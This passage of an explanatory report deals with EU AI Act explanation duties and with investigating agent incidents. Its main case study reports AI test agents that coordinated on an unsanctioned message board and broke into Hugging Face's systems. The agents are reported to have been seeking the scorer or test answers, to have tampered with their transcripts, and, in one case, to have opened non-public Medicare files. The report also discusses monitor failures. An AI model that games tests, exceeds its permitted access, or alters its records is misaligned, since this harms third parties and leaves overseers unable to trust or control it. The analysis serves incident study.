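Srinivasan doesn't give evidence of how common these chains are, and Pan and colleagues found that few of the deployed systems they surveyed mainly served other software or agents. An insurer that chooses its fraud-detection supplier in advance can require access to records in the contract. The problem Srinivasan describes is most serious where agents choose each other without such a contract.

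### What European law requires

The main logging requirements in the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring, and pricing or risk assessment in life and health insurance. Handling a claim for a kitchen floor isn't on the list, so the requirements probably wouldn't apply to the insurer in this example.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but for most uses the Act doesn't list what each entry must contain. Under Articles 19 and 26, the system's provider and its deployer (the organisation that uses it) must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Deployers also have to monitor the system and assign its oversight to competent people. If the system makes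 or helps make decisions about individuals, deployers generally have to tell those individuals that they are using it.

Because of the phrase "under their control", the insurer and the fraud firm could each keep everything the Act requires without either having the complete record. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about information and technical access. It is hard to see how that would work for an agent that the orchestrator first contacts mid-run.

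Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer has to explain the role of the AI system and "the main elements of the decision taken".

An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave companies more time to prepare for the Act's high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter but depends on the same high-risk classification, so in practice it probably won't apply until December 2027 either.

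### Explaining a decision without explaining the model

Article 86 doesn't require companies to explain a language model's internal computation, so they can meet their duty to explain before researchers understand that computation. An applicant can learn what role the system played and which facts and rules decided the outcome without knowing how the model computed each word. Similarly, when a human claims handler refuses a claim, the customer receives the reason and the evidence for it, and nobody expects the handler to explain what happened in their brain.

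Europe's data protection law already works in a similar way for fully automated decisions based on personal data. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

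The insurer could give the homeowner an explanation of this kind in a short letter. It refused her claim because its system recorded that she found the leak on 3 February, 35 days before she reported it, and her policy allows 14. It would have paid if the recorded date had been 3 March. She could see the mistake at once and send the plumber's report to correct it. To write the letter, the insurer needs a record of the date its agents used and a rerun with the right one, but it doesn't need to know why the evidence agent's model misread the month.

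Explaining a decision is harder when it rests on a judgement instead of a date. If the fraud agent answers "high risk" after weighing a dozen details, the insurer may need many reruns to find out which of them mattered. It can't rely on the agent's own explanation, which may not reflect how the agent reached its answer. A company can avoid some of this difficulty by having agents find the dates and the relevant clause, then using ordinary code to count the days and apply the limit. The insurer could explain the code's step completely, and a person could check the dates and the clause against the original documents.

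## Investigations of incidents involving agents

Incident investigators may have to establish which decision is in question and whose system made it before they can look for reasons, whereas an insurer explaining a refused claim already knows both. Investigators had to establish both in July 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

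The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and each agent was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered about 5%.

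METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems. Two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report.

### Two companies with separate records

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had the agents' instructions and reasoning, but nobody there had connected them with an attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

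The two companies made the connection on 20 July. While following up an alert about its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. A shared trace identifier doesn't help when one company doesn't know that the other's agents are in its systems.

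### Warnings that didn't lead to action

OpenAI reports that in late May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't recognise how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

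In these cases people saw the evidence and misjudged it. Much of the agents' written reasoning went unread, because OpenAI mostly monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents rather than that of agents in research tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI expanded the monitor after learning what these agents had done, so this result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch an unfamiliar kind of misconduct.

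OpenAI took much longer to discover another incident. In June 2026, one of its agents opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. The AI Act's requirement to keep logs for at least six months would preserve the evidence during such a delay but wouldn't shorten it. To detect an incident sooner, someone needs a reason to check the logs, or a monitor has to check them even when nobody suspects a problem.

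### Reading 1,300 transcripts

METR's team had a copy of the message board, which contained about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus some entries the team couldn't classify. It also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

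The investigators therefore had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to warn people. For each kind, the model picked out relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated entries and some chosen at random, then wrote up what they found. The investigators checked what they could of the resulting analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages. The work used about \$400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

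To check whether the transcripts were complete, the team picked 100 random messages from the board and had an agent search the transcripts for each one's author. The agent found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and a likely author for six more. The single failure suggests that few authors were missing, although with a sample of 100, the true share that could be found might be as low as about 95%. Some transcripts had gaps, so METR estimates that they covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

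This check made a large difference. OpenAI had at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. While working with that set, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project. They learned from the larger set that it was an agent's name, and that one agent using that name had given other agents hundreds of assignments.

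The agents that did the reading also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent under investigation had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The agent that wrote up this episode didn't make the deception clear, and a second agent, asked to review the behaviour, said the write-up might have been too harsh. METR warns that its report may make the agents seem better intentioned or better organised than they were. It also couldn't rule out deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. A second reading by another company's model would have been a useful check.

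The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent saw a clock. The median error in tests was 12 seconds, but estimates could be off by hours where an agent rarely saw a clock. The estimates are accurate enough for a day-by-day account of the attack, but may not show which of two agents had an idea first.

### What the agents were looking for

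The reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. In August, OpenAI likewise reported an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR, however, concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the test was scored. A motive here is a purpose that an agent wrote in its chain of thought.

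METR's explanation depends on what the agents believed. Many had worked out that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. They had also found a way to produce the codes that the test accepted as proof of success. They didn't submit these codes because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. An investigator who saw only their actions would find it hard to understand why they broke into another company when they could already produce the codes.

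METR also looked at the hour in which the most agents joined the attack, and had agents label the reasons given by the 100 that joined then. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtain shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
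| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the top two reasons, so these counts can't establish which mattered more. When the labelling agent had to choose one main motive for each, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other runs for about 30%. These categories overlap, because an agent might want the record of another run to see how the test had scored it. METR says it didn't have time to inspect the labels in detail. The 100 agents joined when the attack was already under way, and the agents that began looking for Hugging Face credentials two days earlier may have had different reasons.

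There is fairly good evidence that most of these agents were interested in the scorer, but weaker evidence that this was their main motive. A direct test would be to give an agent the scorer's code just before it joined the attack and see whether it still took part. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had shut down the main model after the incident. The agents' stated reasons also might not be their real ones, although METR searched for attempts to manipulate the chain of thought to fool the scorer and found none.

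OpenAI's account may differ partly because the company examined a longer period. In its review of training, most cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of files. The attack on Hugging Face could therefore look like another attempt to find answers, even if many agents had a different aim by then.

### Altered records and earlier causes

The reports also differ on whether agents succeeded in tampering with their records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made the recorded tool calls differ from what happened. The cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler changes. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if those logs were separate from the transcripts METR received, but neither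 report settles this. Tampering is a problem for explaining agents' decisions in general, because the attribution methods described earlier assume that the trace is accurate.

Only OpenAI investigated how the behaviour arose in training. It set the dates that METR could examine, and the two agreed on seven questions, none of which covered training or the effectiveness of safeguards. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and accepts that this could take weeks or months. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped OpenAI with its own investigation.

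OpenAI found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels to communicate during training, and that training had rewarded this. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

The test also seems to have contributed. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This fits METR's explanation that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. However, hard tasks may have kept agents working longer, and agents allowed to reason longer were more likely to join the board.

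In experiments after the incident, OpenAI also tested the models with the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product, and their tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its previous level. These experiments are better evidence of cause than the pattern of unsolved tasks, but OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together and calls the results preliminary. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safer than its research tests.

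METR's independence had limits too. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where noted in the text. METR also acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions.

### Interaction or one agent's conduct

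Some of the misconduct didn't depend on agents interacting. In May, an agent acting alone tried to get the internet access it needed to complete a spreadsheet task. Individual agents also made several of the discoveries behind the attack on Hugging Face, and a single agent might have got partway into the company's systems.

The scale of the attack depended on interaction between the agents. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Participation then rose to over 90%. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were already taking part. Agents near the end of their budgets also ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, and some left results for other agents to use after they themselves had stopped. METR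 thinks the group achieved things that even a very long-running single agent probably couldn't have, but says it would need more experiments to be sure how difficult some of those things were.

Agents occasionally restrained one another. One agent found email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent, but another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. No agent tried to warn a human about the attack. In all the transcripts, METR found only three to six cases of an agent even considering a warning about any misconduct.

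The Medicare case looks simpler, since one agent opened the files and its conduct alone could account for what happened.

Interaction between programs played a larger part in the official account of the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their joint findings almost five months later. They described how one large automated order to sell stock index futures met high-speed trading programs that bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. Prices fell and other buyers withdrew. Each program could follow its own rules correctly and still contribute to the crash, like the inventory and pricing agents in the games console example.

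The exchange where the futures were traded disputed the importance of the large order, and researchers have since argued over the cause of the crash. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain whom the 2010 report had not identified, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel. They said his conduct had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty to related charges the following year. Regulators had detailed trading records, and the trading programs followed rules that their owners could read, but people still disagreed about which orders had caused the crash. Investigators of incidents involving language-model agents also have to work out which actions caused the outcome, but they can't read the rules behind the agents' decisions.

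### How common such incidents are

The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents meant to work separately can organise a large intrusion without a person directing them, but it doesn't show how often this happens. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that used the board were at most about 6% of them. That percentage doesn't apply to other systems, because these agents had reduced safeguards and an unusually long time to work on their tasks, many of which were impossible. They also read each other's messages, so the attack by 700 of them is one incident rather than 700 independent failures.

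OpenAI describes the case as a rare combination of events, and it may well be, but some of those events were not rare on their own. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and METR notes reports of similar improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

Counting known incidents wouldn't give a reliable rate either. The Medicare case would have been missing from any count made in July, and companies are more likely to investigate serious incidents than minor ones. To estimate a rate, a company would need to examine a random sample of its agents' runs, including those that seemed to go well. After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs from training and testing. Those runs are a much better basis for estimating frequency than a single incident, but they differ from the work agents do for customers.
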